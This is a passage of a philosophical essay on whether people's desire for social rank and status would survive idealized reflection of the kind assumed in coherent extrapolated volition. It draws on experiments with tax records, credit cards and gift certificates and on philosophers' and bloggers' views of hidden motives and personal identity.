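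The change let people find out where they stood and let others find out too, and either could have affected them. Perez-Truglia presents suggestive evidence that some of the effect, but probably not all, came from changes in how people saw their own relative income. The rest may have come from how others treated them. Perez-Truglia mentions an anecdote about schoolchildren who bullied classmates after discovering online that the classmates' parents were poor. A bullied child would have good reason to dislike a low rank even without caring about rank for its own sake.

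Norway is also a small test of what accurate information does. Access to the tax lists seems to have made income matter more to how people felt, which should discourage anyone who expected the truth to make people care less about income rank. However, the lists contained only incomes. They didn't improve anyone's understanding of what a high income is worth, which is the information that Brandt thought might weaken the desire.

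### Whether the motive is fundamental

Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, reviewed research from many fields. They counted a motive as fundamental if people's health and well-being depend on satisfying it, it guides what they do and which settings they prefer, and they react strongly to threats to it. The motive also had to be universal and not derive from another motive. They concluded that the desire for status meets these conditions. They report that it matters to people of different cultures, genders, ages and personalities, and that it doesn't seem to be a mere by-product of the need to belong.

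The desire for status could be universal even though the women in Pennsylvania were indifferent to applause, since people can share a motive and respond to different signs of status. Charness and colleagues found no difference between men and women in how seeing the rankings affected their work.

The conclusion is less relevant to rank than it sounds, because the review defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference people receive from others. Ann, Ben and Cara can all be well respected and admired at once. A fundamental motive in this sense also need not be a final desire. The review lists self-esteem among the things that depend on status, so people might want status largely to think well of themselves. If so, people who already think well of themselves should want status less.

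### Platinum cards

Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues (2017), in *Status Goods*, first checked whether people pay for status at all, then tested this prediction. They worked with an Indonesian bank that issued classic, gold and platinum credit cards. New customers normally needed an annual income of about $35,500 to qualify for a platinum card, and only 10% of the bank's active card customers qualified. The card was dark purple, with "Platinum" across the front. Outside expensive shopping malls near Jakarta, 93 of 113 people knew that it required a higher income than the gold card, but only 59% of a later, broader sample did.

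Ordinary sales of such a card can't show a desire for status, because it also comes with a higher credit limit, airport lounge access and discounts. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore had the bank create a card that had all these benefits but looked exactly like a gold card. Callers offered upgrades to 835 gold-card customers, at about $26 a year on top of their existing fee. They told most customers that the bank had picked them at random, so that the offer wouldn't flatter them.

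Of customers offered a platinum card, 21.0% accepted, compared with 13.7% of those offered the same benefits on a gold card. The card's appearance accounted for about a third of the demand for it. A 25% discount on the gold version raised acceptance by an estimated 3.7 percentage points, about half as much as the platinum design did. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that customers valued the design at around $15.50 a year on average, but they call this figure only suggestive, partly because the bank offered the discount only to people who had already refused the full price.

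Few customers seem to have refused the unusual gold version because they distrusted it or felt insulted. When an interviewer later asked those who had refused it, only 1% doubted that the benefits were the same and nobody reported taking offence. Most said that the fee was too high or that they rarely used their card. A more serious weakness is that callers described the platinum card as elegant and said that everybody would notice the difference, which may have created some of the desire that the experiment was supposed to measure.

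Records of how 2,492 customers used their credit cards suggest that they wanted other people to see their platinum cards. Platinum customers with the lowest credit limits made 17.5% of their transactions in places such as restaurants, bars and cinemas, compared with 11.4% for gold customers with the highest limits. This share didn't differ significantly between customers with different limits on the same kind of card. Platinum customers didn't go to restaurants noticeably more often, so they were probably using the card there in place of cash or other cards. Nearly half of them owned another card that offered cash back, so they gave up money by using the platinum one. But the bank didn't assign the cards at random, and people who like to be noticed may be more likely to get a platinum card.

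### When poorer customers get the same card

The gold and platinum offers differed in design as well as status, so some customers may just have preferred the purple card. A second experiment avoided this problem. Callers offered existing platinum customers a new "diamond" card at a slightly higher price and told them that it differed from their present card only in design and colour. They also told some customers, truthfully, that the bank had lowered the income requirement for platinum, so that many people with lower incomes than theirs could now have a platinum card but not a diamond one.

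Of the 42 customers who heard this news, 17 wanted the diamond card, compared with 11 of the 51 who didn't hear it. Everyone who said yes also agreed to pay about a dollar to receive a formal offer. The news changed who else could have a platinum card but not what the card could buy, so the platinum card is a positional good in Brighouse and Swift's sense. But with so few customers, a difference this large could arise by chance about 7% of the time if the news had no effect.

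Neither experiment removed every benefit of status. Bursztyn and colleagues removed the practical benefits of the card, but not those of looking rich. A platinum customer might still hope for business contacts, a more impressed date or, as Bursztyn and colleagues mention, better treatment from restaurant staff in future. *On the value of modesty* (2022), which takes the Indonesian experiment as its starting point, reports that people refrain from signalling their status when it benefits them to seem cooperative. That suggests people display status partly for strategic reasons. But people can hide their status and still want it. A negotiator might leave an expensive watch at home, for example, and still enjoy being the richest person in the room.

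The card also works as a signal only because other people don't know its owner's income. In Norway, they could look it up. Under full information, nobody would learn anything new from the card, so idealized reflection might well remove the demand for it. People who wanted the card to look rich might then compete for actual wealth instead.

### Raising self-esteem

Bursztyn and colleagues first tried to raise customers' self-esteem within the card experiment. In a new group of 167 customers, callers asked some to describe something they were proud of and asked the others about their media habits. Demand for the platinum card appeared to fall among those asked what they were proud of, while demand for the gold version stayed the same. But the bank had reduced the size of the experiment after it began, and the estimates were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

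They tested the idea again online with 405 people. Half wrote about an event that had made them feel proud or successful, and the others summarized the last film they had seen. Everyone then chose between a $500 gift certificate for Old Navy, an ordinary clothing brand, and certificates of various amounts for Armani, a luxury brand. Participants entered a lottery for one of the certificates they had chosen, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

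| Value of the Armani certificate | Chose Armani after the film summary | Chose Armani after writing about a proud event |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 15% | 7% |
| $450 | 18% | 11% |
| $500 | 30% | 22% |
| $550 | 42% | 38% |
| $600 | 52% | 45% |

At every value, fewer people in the proud group chose Armani. When the five choices are taken together, the effect is statistically significant by two of the study's methods and narrowly misses the usual threshold by a third. Bursztyn and colleagues stated without qualification in an abstract for the working paper that raising self-esteem reduces demand for status goods, but in the published article they call the evidence suggestive.

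The published wording is more accurate, because self-esteem may not explain the effect. The writing exercise raised self-esteem by only 0.17 standard deviations, yet at $400 it reduced the share of people choosing Armani by 8 percentage points. If self-esteem were the only cause and its effect were proportional, raising it by a full standard deviation would reduce the share by 48 points, but only 15% chose Armani in the first place. Among those who summarized a film, people with higher self-esteem were about as likely to choose Armani as others. The researchers reply that self-confident people may also go to more places where luxury clothes are useful, which could hide the link. They also acknowledge that the exercise might have affected people's thinking or self-control.

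Even if higher self-esteem reduced demand for Armani, 22% of the proud group still preferred it at equal value. This doesn't show that these people want status for its own sake. The boost to self-esteem was small and brief, so most of the desire should remain even if insecurity explained all of it. Some people may also think that Armani makes better clothes.

It is also unclear what changed in the people who changed their minds. When they ranked eight parts of life, such as family, work and financial success, by importance, the proud group gave much the same answers as the others. They seem to have wanted status less without deciding that it mattered less, much as someone who has just eaten buys less food. Some may also have written about winning a prize or a promotion. If remembering that they had once come first was enough for them, the exercise satisfied their desire for rank rather than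 replacing it with something else.

This modestly supports Rawls and those who think equal respect would calm much of the rivalry for status. If a few minutes of writing can reduce demand for a luxury brand, lasting security might reduce it much more. But people adapt to what they have, so Helen could get used to feeling secure and start to want the head's post again.

### Desire, habit and reflection

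The students who paid to move up a place in a ranking shown on a screen were no better off for it, but they had spent years in schools where a higher rank brought praise, university admission and better jobs. They may have sought rank in the laboratory out of habit. If so, they would lose that habit in a world where rank never brought rewards.

Natural selection could have produced a similar desire over a much longer period. Frank (2005) argues that some food was available even in the worst famines of early human societies, and that it went to people with relatively large holdings. People who cared strongly about their relative holdings would have put more effort into getting ahead, making them more likely to survive. A desire with this history could persist whether or not rank brings any benefit now.

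A habit of seeking rank can also turn into a final desire, as the desire for money does in Mill's example. We can tell a habit from a final desire by whether the person still seeks rank after having time to notice that it brings nothing. In the French experiment, students who could see their ranks but not tamper with them kept up their effort through all ten periods, while the effort of those who saw only their own scores declined. But ten two-minute periods are too short to break a habit formed at school, so this result fits either explanation.

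These researchers also didn't ask people to do anything like idealized reflection. The bank's customers decided during a telephone call whether they wanted a platinum card. Nobody asked them to picture owning it for ten years, to consider why they wanted it, or to think about the customers who couldn't have one. On reflection, someone who accepted might be ashamed of the motive or might endorse it completely.

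### A more discriminating experiment

A better experiment would remove both the benefits of rank and the audience for it, and would run for months. Participants would do a paid task each week and privately learn their rank among people they would never meet. They could then pay to lower a rival's recorded score. The rival would never find out, the researchers would see only totals for large groups, and the records would have no other use. Halfway through, half of the participants would join small groups that gave them regular appreciation and equal respect. This would be a stronger and more lasting boost than writing a single page about a proud moment.

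| Main reason for wanting rank | Pays for a secret lead at first? | Still pays after months? | Still pays once self-respect is secure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money or other benefits | No | No | No |
| Other people's admiration | No | No | No |
| Habit from settings where rank pays | Yes | No | Yes, until the habit fades |
| Protection of self-respect | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank for its own sake | Yes | Yes | Yes |

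People who mainly wanted to be good at the task would have no reason to pay to lower a rival's score. Malicious people would have a reason, but they would target rivals ranked below them as well as those ranked above.

The participants who still paid at the end could then go through a version of Brandt's procedure. Some would repeatedly and vividly picture relevant facts, such as how little their lead had changed their lives and how they had come to want it. The others would picture unrelated but equally dull or unpleasant facts just as often. If both groups stopped paying, repetition had probably weakened the desire, as Piper and Sennett feared. If only the first group stopped, the content of the facts would explain the change.

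## Do people disown a status motive once they see it?

Participants in such an experiment would know they were paying for rank, but in ordinary life people may pursue status without realizing it. Suppose Helen donates every year towards a new children's ward. She sincerely believes she does it for the children, but she gives partly because the hospital engraves donors' names in its lobby. Idealized reflection includes self-knowledge, so she would become aware of this motive, but that doesn't settle how she would respond to it.

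### Status motives that people don't notice

The biologist Robert Trivers argued that people deceive themselves to deceive others more convincingly, since someone who believes a false story shows no signs of lying. In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson applied this idea to charity, education, medicine and politics. They argued that people often act in these areas for selfish reasons, such as gaining status, and hide those reasons even from themselves.

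In blog posts that Panickssery reprints in *Our Motives*, Hanson had suggested why such ignorance might be useful. Nomadic foragers punish bragging and giving orders, if necessary with exile or death. Most social rules also forbid consciously looking for ways around them. A forager who gained influence while sincerely trying to be helpful would therefore be safer than one who schemed for it.

Helen's gifts show how hard it is to establish a hidden motive. Suppose she gives 600 when her gift is anonymous and 1,000 when the hospital names her. She might be paying the extra 400 for recognition, or she might hope her example will persuade colleagues to give. The hospital could separate these explanations by announcing that "a surgeon" had given 1,000, which would still encourage others but give her no credit. If she then went back to giving 600, the extra 400 was probably for recognition, but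 the first 600 never depended on it.

A behaviour can also serve status without the person wanting status. In two polls by Hanson, people estimated that anybody is enjoying the view from a window or patio with a fine outlook only about 1% of the time. Since ten households could share one such spot cheaply, he concluded that people buy private views largely to display wealth. Some readers answered that they just dislike sharing and renting. Hanson replied that this dislike might be how the human mind gets people to display wealth. He may be right, but a buyer who looked inward would then find a dislike of sharing and no wish for status to disown. As with the argument from origins, explaining why a desire exists doesn't show that a different desire lies behind it.

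The behavioural scientist Nick Chater doubts that there are hidden motives to find. In a World Economic Forum article (2018), he argues that conscious thoughts and the brain processes behind them are completely different in kind, so nobody can make an unconscious motive conscious. On his view, Helen would notice that she gives more when people know about it and would have to decide what to make of that, but she would not be uncovering a hidden wish for recognition. The pattern in her giving would be real, but reflection would partly create her motives instead of only revealing them.

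### Whose desires should count?

If hidden motives exist, a theory of extrapolated values has to specify whether they count among the person's values. Dai posed the problem in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009) with a deliberately simple imaginary agent. Its unconscious part, the master, has fixed goals of health, sex, status and power. Its conscious part, the slave, controls everything the agent says and does. The master influences the slave through pleasure and pain, and by changing what the slave wants as an end in itself.

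Dai's example is a number theorist. The master gives the slave a passion for mathematics because mathematics is a way to gain status. The slave doesn't know this and honestly reports loving numbers for their own sake. When other routes to status look better, the number theorist suddenly feels that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and takes up politics and philanthropy. Dai had the philosopher Bertrand Russell in mind. The model also explains how someone can sincerely seek power for the sake of others, then lose interest in them after getting it.

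Dai saw three possible answers to the question of whose preferences to extract. The first treats the agent as a whole, which makes status a final desire and the love of numbers instrumental. The second counts only the conscious part, perhaps because only conscious beings matter morally. But the conscious part's goals keep changing, so the result would depend on when they were extracted. The third seeks a compromise. Dai attributed this answer to Hanson but didn't understand the reasons for it.

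A compromise between Helen's unconscious and conscious parts depends on how much weight each gets. Suppose her unconscious part values the post of head at 8 and a quiet research post at 2, while her conscious part values them at 3 and 7. Adding the values favours becoming head, by 11 to 9, but if her conscious part counts double, research wins by 16 to 14. The model doesn't specify these weights. In a comment, Hanson suggested that the conscious part could adopt values closer to the unconscious ones, so that they would need less adjustment. He added that this would have a drawback, because a difference between what people profess and what drives them often helps them attract allies.

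Yudkowsky denied that there was a second party whose interests might count. He replied to Dai that people are "slaves with dead masters", meaning that evolution left behind a mass of unconscious influences that have no coherent plan and make little sense outside the conditions in which humans evolved. He considered these influences an inseparable part of a person but felt no duty to treat them as a separate person. Dai objected that his model was about unconscious parts of a living mind, not evolution. Yudkowsky's description is more plausible as psychology than Dai's, since the number theorist's master would have to be very shrewd about careers. Another reader pointed out that far too few people gain status from mathematics to explain how many devote themselves to it.

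### Alexander's defence of the conscious mind

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, had discussed a similar conflict a few months earlier in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009). In his example, a man loses his wife and children because of his drinking and says he wishes he could stop. On what Alexander calls the Naive Theory, the man really wants to stop, but an unconscious force takes over his actions. On the Cynic's Theory, which Alexander found in the economist Bryan Caplan's work, he really prefers to drink and says otherwise because people pity a drinker who repents.

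Alexander argued that the theories describe the same facts. Under both, the conscious mind can sincerely want to stop while something else determines what the man does. They differ only in which preference counts as real. As some evidence that the wish to stop is sincere, he said that people fight such habits in secret. He had tried methods against procrastination without telling anyone, and dieters who eat cake when alone feel guilty about it.

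Alexander sided with the conscious mind because it can reason, respond to moral arguments and have experiences. Yudkowsky had taken a similar position in *Self-deception* (2007), arguing that if the part of a person that speaks wants to become more rational, others can ally with that part and need not assume hypocrisy. Siding with the conscious mind suits theories of idealized reflection, which give reasoning authority over desire. But it doesn't settle what happens to a status motive, because the conscious mind can endorse one. For example, a champion might be delighted to discover that she trained mainly for glory.

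In *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents* (2010), Alexander expanded Dai's model to explain more kinds of inner conflict, and readers raised several objections. One said that evolving better ways to hide lies would be simpler than evolving a conscious mind to be fooled. Another did not feel divided and thought that awareness was just a property that some mental activity has and some lacks. A third pointed out that people often state selfish goals openly. Alexander admitted that he had wrongly assumed most readers already accepted the model's premises, but he knew of no better account. One commenter drew a testable prediction from the model, that people should procrastinate less when they can impress others only by finishing a task, not by seeming to work on it, but he wasn't sure this was true even of his own life.

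### Reading values from action or from reflection

Goetz's readers had the same dispute in 2010, after he inferred what people value from how the rich and famous behave. One reader objected that actions reflect every process in a person's brain, including some the person would rather not have. He argued that people have to think about what they value to find out, probably a lot, and that most haven't. Another reader answered that those who believe they have worked out their values are often the most confused, and that people's behaviour is more consistent than the values they profess.

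A third reader noticed that the other two were answering different questions. "What someone values" can mean what moves them most now, or what they would value at the end of reflection (their extrapolated values). Behaviour is good evidence of what moves someone now, but their present opinion of their values can be as misleading a guide to their extrapolated values as their behaviour is. The reader added that people who think they have reflected a great deal may not have.

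Goetz defended relying on the evidence of people's actions at greater length in *Ethics is not geometry*. He argued that nobody can cleanly separate a person's preferences from the habits and reasoning they use to pursue them. He retold a story, which may not be true, about a psychology professor who paced while lecturing on conditioning. His students looked interested when he moved to the left of the room and bored when he moved to the right. By the end of the term he was giving his whole lecture from the front left corner, and was surprised to learn this when they asked him why. Goetz thought there was no right answer about whether the professor had a bias towards the left or a preference for an attentive class.

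This is convincing about the professor before the students asked. Afterwards, we can also observe how he responded. If he laughed and began pacing again, he didn't much want attention that required staying in the corner, though he probably did if he stayed. What people do after discovering a motive is both an action and a product of reflection, so both sides could accept it as evidence. *Conditional revealed preference* takes a similar middle position, that a person's real preferences show in what they would do in substantially different situations, for instance with other information. It dismisses analysis in terms of CEV as largely spurious, because nobody can compute CEV and CEV doesn't predict what people do when they learn only a little more. Looking at what people do after a discovery makes the question testable, but a first reaction to unwelcome news may differ from a considered one.

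### Four responses to discovery

Helen could respond in at least four ways on learning that she gives partly for recognition.

Helen might disown the motive. If she would still reject it after full reflection, her extrapolated values would include the children's ward but not her name on the wall. Alexander later proposed testing a desire by asking whether the person would press a button to remove it. A dieter who craves a biscuit would press it, but a boy who wants to be an astronaut would refuse, because without the ambition he would never become one. If Helen would press a button that secretly removed her pleasure in recognition, she has disowned it. A refusal would be harder to interpret, since one of Alexander's readers hated procrastinating but avoided trying the remedies for fear that they might work.

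A hospital donor who sees her status motive might accept it and decide that there is nothing wrong with enjoying some credit. The motive would then remain in her extrapolated values. It would be more likely to cause conflict if she wanted her name at the top of the donor wall than if she only wanted to be thanked, because the hospital can thank every donor but can put only one name at the top.

Helen might also keep giving because she has visited the ward so often that she would support it even if nobody knew. Her wish for recognition would explain why she began, but her extrapolated values would contain only her concern for the children. In Dai's model, this response would be unstable, because the unconscious part of her mind would replace her interest in the ward once it stopped bringing status. Dai's readers disagreed about whether it would be kind to protect someone from such changes.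 One argued that a boy whose desires nobody could alter would love sweets and video games forever. Another replied that this would be good for the boy. This reader was glad to have outgrown video games, but thought the change had been close to a death for the person they were 15 years earlier.

Finally, she might hide the motive better. She could refuse the engraving and make sure a talkative colleague found out about it. Her desire for status would be as strong as before, though her words and most visible actions would suggest otherwise. An extrapolation that relied on what people say about themselves would get her values wrong. If she also hid the motive from herself, her reflection would be incomplete, because idealized reflection requires self-knowledge.

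It is hard to distinguish disowning a motive from hiding it. In a group that admires humility, giving up recognition is a good way to gain it, as Dai's view of morality as a status game would predict. Helen might notice this and try to stop taking pleasure in her own humility, but her friends might admire that too. Still, a renunciation made for show can become genuine, just as a person who takes up running to impress someone may come to love it. Helen's extrapolated values depend on whether she would stand by her renunciation if nobody could find out.

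Hanson predicted in 2006 that most people who notice their own hypocrisy try harder to live up to their ideals and think they have succeeded, when they have mostly added another layer of self-deception. His example is a donor who agrees that other people's charities do little good but has read an article showing that their own charity helps. He thought young people have more power to change what they want, and that people generally overestimate this power. He guessed that people forced to be honest would more often admit to low motives than replace them with high ones. He offered no data for these claims.

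### What people say about themselves and others

*Honestly, why are you driving a BMW?* (Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, 2006) reports a representative survey about buying cars in which most people described their own concern for status as minor compared with other people's. These answers can't all be right. If Ann, Ben and Cara each rate their own concern at 2 out of 10 and the others' at 6, their ratings of themselves average 2 and their ratings of each other average 6, although both sets describe the same three people. Respondents may be misjudging themselves, misjudging others or misleading the interviewer.

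*Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?* (Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of asking. It gave 4,934 Americans up to five imaginary choices each. In one illustration, a person can earn $100,000 and have others know it, or earn $90,000 while others believe they earn $120,000. Choosing the second option means giving up $10,000 to look richer. The options also varied in how much other people earned on average.

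When asked directly what they would choose, participants on average preferred to look poorer than they were. In another version, participants earned a bonus for correctly predicting the most common choice, and the preference reversed. Their answers implied that people would give up 0.259% of their income to have others think it 1% higher. Someone earning $50,000 would pay about $130 a year to appear to earn $500 more.

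Bottan and colleagues attribute the reversal to a taboo against vanity and treat the predictions as better evidence of what people want. Using the predictions this way assumes that participants expected others to choose as they would themselves. But if people think others care more about status than they themselves do, as the car survey suggests, the predictions would exaggerate the desire to look rich. People's actual preferences could lie anywhere between the two sets of answers.

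The study also tried to separate being richer than others from looking richer. By the same predictions, people would give up only 0.164% of their income to make everyone else 1% poorer. That would improve both how rich they were relative to others and how rich they looked, so if they also valued being ahead in private, it should have been worth more to them than looks alone. Bottan and colleagues estimate that being richer is at most 19.3% as important as looking richer. However, some participants would have paid to make others richer, perhaps because they expected better public services, and this could mask a private pleasure in being ahead.

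If the estimate is roughly right, many people care more about having others see their wealth than about being richer than others, but few admit it when asked. Some of them may know that they want to look rich and prefer not to say so. Neither study presented participants with evidence of their own motives, so neither shows whether people would disown a desire for status once they recognized it in themselves.

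### Attempts to change how people see themselves

People may also fail to see a motive when the evidence is in front of them. In 2009 Hanson described an experiment in which participants recorded a one-minute television commercial and then watched themselves. The researchers explained which gestures reveal that a person is outgoing. Strangers' ratings of the recordings matched the participants' scores on an indirect test of how outgoing they were. The participants' own ratings didn't, even when they were paid for accuracy. They used the recordings to judge how anxious they had been at that moment, but not to revise their view of how anxious they generally were.

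Hanson found this terrifying. A milder reading is that people reasonably trust a lifetime's experience over one minute of film. But Helen could be even slower to recognize that she wanted her name on a wall, because vanity, unlike being outgoing, is something to be ashamed of. Brandt requires vivid, repeated reflection, which is meant to overcome this kind of resistance, but the experiment included nothing like it.

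In a 2018 study by the psychologist Jochen Gebauer and colleagues, people rated themselves more favourably after yoga or meditation, practices recommended for quieting the ego, than at times when they hadn't practised. The study followed 93 yoga students for 15 weeks and 162 meditators for four. Self-ratings rose in both groups, apparently because the practice had become more important to participants' sense of who they were. This suggests how someone could come to take pride in having overcome pride. But the study doesn't show whether these practices weaken a desire for status, because thinking well of oneself isn't the same as wanting to outrank others. The researchers also didn't ask participants to examine their motives.

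Tim Kasser and colleagues came closer to changing a relevant desire in 2014, when they randomly assigned American adolescents to a control group or to a programme that encouraged them to share and save as well as spend. Among those who were highly materialistic at the start, the programme reduced materialism, and their self-esteem rose over the following months compared with the control group's. This complements the finding that raising self-esteem may reduce demand for luxury brands, because here the change in values came first. But materialism includes a love of comfort and possessions as well as a wish for status. The programme also promoted particular values, so the adolescents may have been persuaded, or may have learned what to say, without discovering anything about themselves.

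A direct test would show people their own records. Suppose 100 donors learn that they give more when they are named, and all of them can choose to make their future gifts anonymously. For 50 of them, the charity publishes a list of those who choose anonymity, and for the other 50 it keeps the choice secret. If 30 of the first group choose anonymity and only 10 of the second do, then about 20 of the 30 public choices depended on an audience, whether the donors wanted admiration or hoped to set an example. The 10 who gave up recognition in secret would be the best evidence that people disown a status motive once they see it.

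## Would removing the desire for rank change who people are

A donor who asks a hospital to leave her name off the wall gives up a small pleasure, but someone who has built a career on being first would give up much more by losing the desire for rank. Ambition, pride, rivalry and the wish to be admired affect which jobs people take, which friends they keep and how hard they work. If idealized reflection removed these motives, the person who remained might want very different things, and it isn't obvious why those wishes should count as the original person's.

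CEV predicts what a changed version of a person would want and acts on that prediction, while the actual person stays as ambitious as before. If a surgeon could remove someone's ambition, we could ask whether the patient was still the same person. The question for CEV is instead whether the imagined self has any authority to speak for the actual one.

### One scientist with and without ambition

Nora is a biochemist who wants to be the best in her field. She works on Sundays because a laboratory in Osaka is close to the same result. She chose her problem partly because solving it would make her famous, and she rewrites each paper until her rivals can find nothing wrong with it. Her closest friend, Tom, was her rival in graduate school, and they still tease each other about who is ahead. She is proud of a prize she won at 30. She keeps her data to herself, and she became cold towards a student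 who overtook her.

Suppose Nora loses her desire to stand above other people, but nothing else about her changes directly. She would share data sooner and be glad about the student's success. She might also check her papers less carefully, because she used to judge whether a paper was good enough by imagining her rivals' criticism. She might abandon the famous problem for an easier one. The teasing would bore her, and Tom might feel he had lost a friend. She would remember winning the prize but not understand why she had cried.

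Few people would miss the coldness or the hoarding, but the desire for rank also produced Nora's careful papers and her friendship, and she could lose both if it were removed. How much of Nora would remain depends on what else she cares about. She would still have a reason to go to the laboratory if she loves biochemistry, but she might not if she only loves winning.

### Whether the desire is her own

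The philosopher Harry Frankfurt asked what makes a desire truly a person's own. Scanlon, in *Reasons and Passions*, credits him with reviving interest in when an action or mental state "belongs" to someone. Frankfurt's answer relies on second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, explains that a second-order volition is a wish for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt called someone with no second-order volitions a wanton. Nora might like feeling competitive and want to keep that desire, but not want it to decide whose name goes first on a paper.

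If Nora wants her ambition to drive her, it is her own in Frankfurt's sense, and it is doubtful that a self without it would represent her. If she wishes it didn't drive her, a self without it may represent her better than she can today. Many people have never considered whether they want their ambition to drive them. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, cites Frankfurt's later view that people identify with the contents of their own minds by default. On that view, an ambition Nora has never examined is hers until she rejects it.

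Peeters objects that ranking desires in a hierarchy implies a judgment about them as well as describing them. If Nora's parents taught her that girls shouldn't show off, her wish to be less ambitious may be less her own than her ambition is, so calling that wish second-order doesn't show that it should override her ambition.

*The Problem of Rational Final Ends* explains the philosopher Bernard Williams's idea of a "ground project", a desire so closely tied to someone's existence that it gives their life meaning and gives them a reason to go on. A ground project can be selfish or altruistic, and it can conflict radically with morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Williams describes much of his work as an attempt to understand how moral theory can avoid alienating people from their deepest values and life-projects.

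Nora's ground project might be to understand how a protein folds, with ambition only helping her persevere. She could then lose the ambition and keep the project. If her project is to be the greatest biochemist alive, losing her ambition would take away what she lives for. That is a serious loss, but it doesn't oblige anyone else to rank below her, just as a tyrant's ground project doesn't oblige anyone to submit to him.

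### Distance between the present and extrapolated self

Yudkowsky distinguishes three distances between a person and their extrapolated wishes. A wish is at a short distance if the person would readily agree with it once it was explained. It is at a medium distance if they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in hindsight. It is at a long distance if they would find it incomprehensible. He puts Fred's wish not to kill Steve at a medium distance, but suspects that people who routinely modified their own minds would consider the distance short.

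This scale works well if Nora is ashamed of her ambition. But a wish can be easy to explain and still require a person to give up most of what she lives for. If Nora fully understands what life without ambition would be like and doesn't want it, the scale has no obvious place for her, because she doesn't readily agree, further argument won't persuade her, and the idea doesn't puzzle her.

CEV offers this second Nora some protection because it checks whether she wants a desire to count. But Yudkowsky refers both to what Fred wants and to what a person would want, so it is unclear whether the present Nora or a partly improved one decides this. CEV also protects her by setting a lower bar for preventing things than for bringing them about. A distantly extrapolated Nora without ambition could stop her from starting a feud she would regret, but would have much less power to demand a world without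 prizes.

### The side effects of changing an emotion

*Changing Emotions*, Yudkowsky's January 2009 essay, considers what would happen if people edited their minds. His main example is a man who wants to become a woman in brain as well as body and still be the same person. Yudkowsky argues that this wish is easy to state but would require an enormous number of changes. A judo expert would need new reflexes. Memories recorded by the old brain might make little sense to the new one, so the person might need a more complex mind that could work in both ways. Changing gradually would not avoid the difficulty, because every intermediate stage would also have to work, and those stages are not products of evolution.

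One reader, a transgender woman, objected that the essay treats gendered behaviour as fixed in the brain at birth. Another thought that identity over time isn't an objective fact, and that someone who makes such a change can simply decide they are still themselves. But the warning about side effects doesn't depend on the example of changing sex. Yudkowsky thought that adding a single emotion might be much easier than changing sex, or might be harder because nobody has tested the resulting mind. Removing ambition raises similar problems, because Nora's memory of the prize, her working habits and her friendship with Tom all developed around her ambition.

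Yudkowsky also warned that someone who makes the wrong change won't want to reverse it. If Nora tried a year without ambition, she might then refuse to end the experiment, and her refusal wouldn't be evidence that it had gone well. A reader replied that a psychotic breakdown can also leave people not wanting to change back, and that refusing every change that might affect identity has terrible consequences of its own. Yudkowsky didn't reject all such changes. He ended by asking, without answering, what distinguishes good emotional changes from bad ones.

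A real case suggests that people who lose a feeling may also find it harder to predict how others will react. *absurd adventure and amygdalectomy* is by a writer who no longer feels fear or disgust, and who attributes this to brain cancer and the surgery that followed. The writer reports doing "suspiciously well" but warns readers about having trouble judging which medical details others might find gruesome. Similarly, if Nora had no desire for rank, she might approve a plan to abolish scientific prizes because she couldn't see why anyone would mind. The writer's warning shows that knowledge can partly make up for a missing feeling, but the difficulty is still a reason to be cautious about letting a self that has lost a desire decide for people who still have it.

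### Judging the change before and after

Even if an edit had no side effects, the person might judge it differently before and after. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve imagines Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school and become a successful banker with a banker's preferences. On a scale from 0 for the worst life to 1 for the best, Paul the artist rates his present life at 0.8 and the banker's life at 0.3. As a banker, he would rate the banker's life at 1.

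If we judge Paul's welfare by his present preferences, we ignore how he would see his own life after the change, but if we use his later preferences, we ignore his present interest in what kind of person he becomes. Voorhoeve thinks this interest is central to human life. For example, someone committed to art wants to go on appreciating it, and a loving partner tries to keep the love alive. Since neither standard is satisfactory, Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with many different outlooks recognize as valuable.

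The difficulty is much smaller when both selves agree. A Nora who is ashamed of her ambition might rate life with it at 0.3 and life without it at 0.8, and the changed Nora would be glad to have lost it. The identity objection matters most for a Nora who is proud of her ambition, whose ratings are reversed. Telling her that she would be happy afterwards doesn't answer the objection, because Paul would also be happy as a banker.

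### Several idealized selves

So far there has been only one changed Nora to consult, but Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that there may be many, with no neutral way to choose among them. People's values are messy, and different reasonable ways of sorting them out may produce different results. One way might give more weight to simple principles and another to strong intuitions. The order in which a person reads books and meets people could also matter, even if they eventually read and meet them all.

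Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical mistakes but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist could see it as brainwashing, while those who have read it think it helped them see the truth. Nora might face the opposite case, a novel that makes ambition look childish to everyone who finishes it. Carlsmith considers testing whether a method of persuasion would have worked whatever its message was. A drug that could make Nora either love or hate competition would fail this test. But the test rules out too much, since people's attachment to their hometown would also fail it: they would have become attached to whatever town they grew up in. It also rules out too little, because the novel works through its content and would pass.

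Letting Nora choose the procedure doesn't fully solve the problem. She may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about ambition, and she could make a mistake. Letting her idealized self choose is circular, because we would first need to know which idealized self to ask. Carlsmith concludes that people should treat their possible selves as advisers. Sometimes nearly all of them would agree, for example in advising against a life devoted to eating bricks. When they disagree, the person has to make a choice that partly creates her values instead of discovering them.

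Suppose ten reasonable procedures all lead Nora to give up her wish to see the Osaka team humiliated, but only five lead her to give up her wish to beat them. She has good reason to think the first wish is a mistake. Whether to keep the second is up to her, and an AI that picked one of the ten procedures would be making that choice for her. One of Carlsmith's readers added that people with firm convictions have more to lose by deferring to such a procedure than people who are still unsure what they value.

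### A human value or an error

A general test for separating real values from errors would make the choice easier, and participants in an online discussion of small talk looked for one. One participant had come to see most socializing as a competition for status and allies, and considered it a waste of mental effort. Another replied that wanting friendship, community and respect is part of being human, even though these desires evolved in small tribes.

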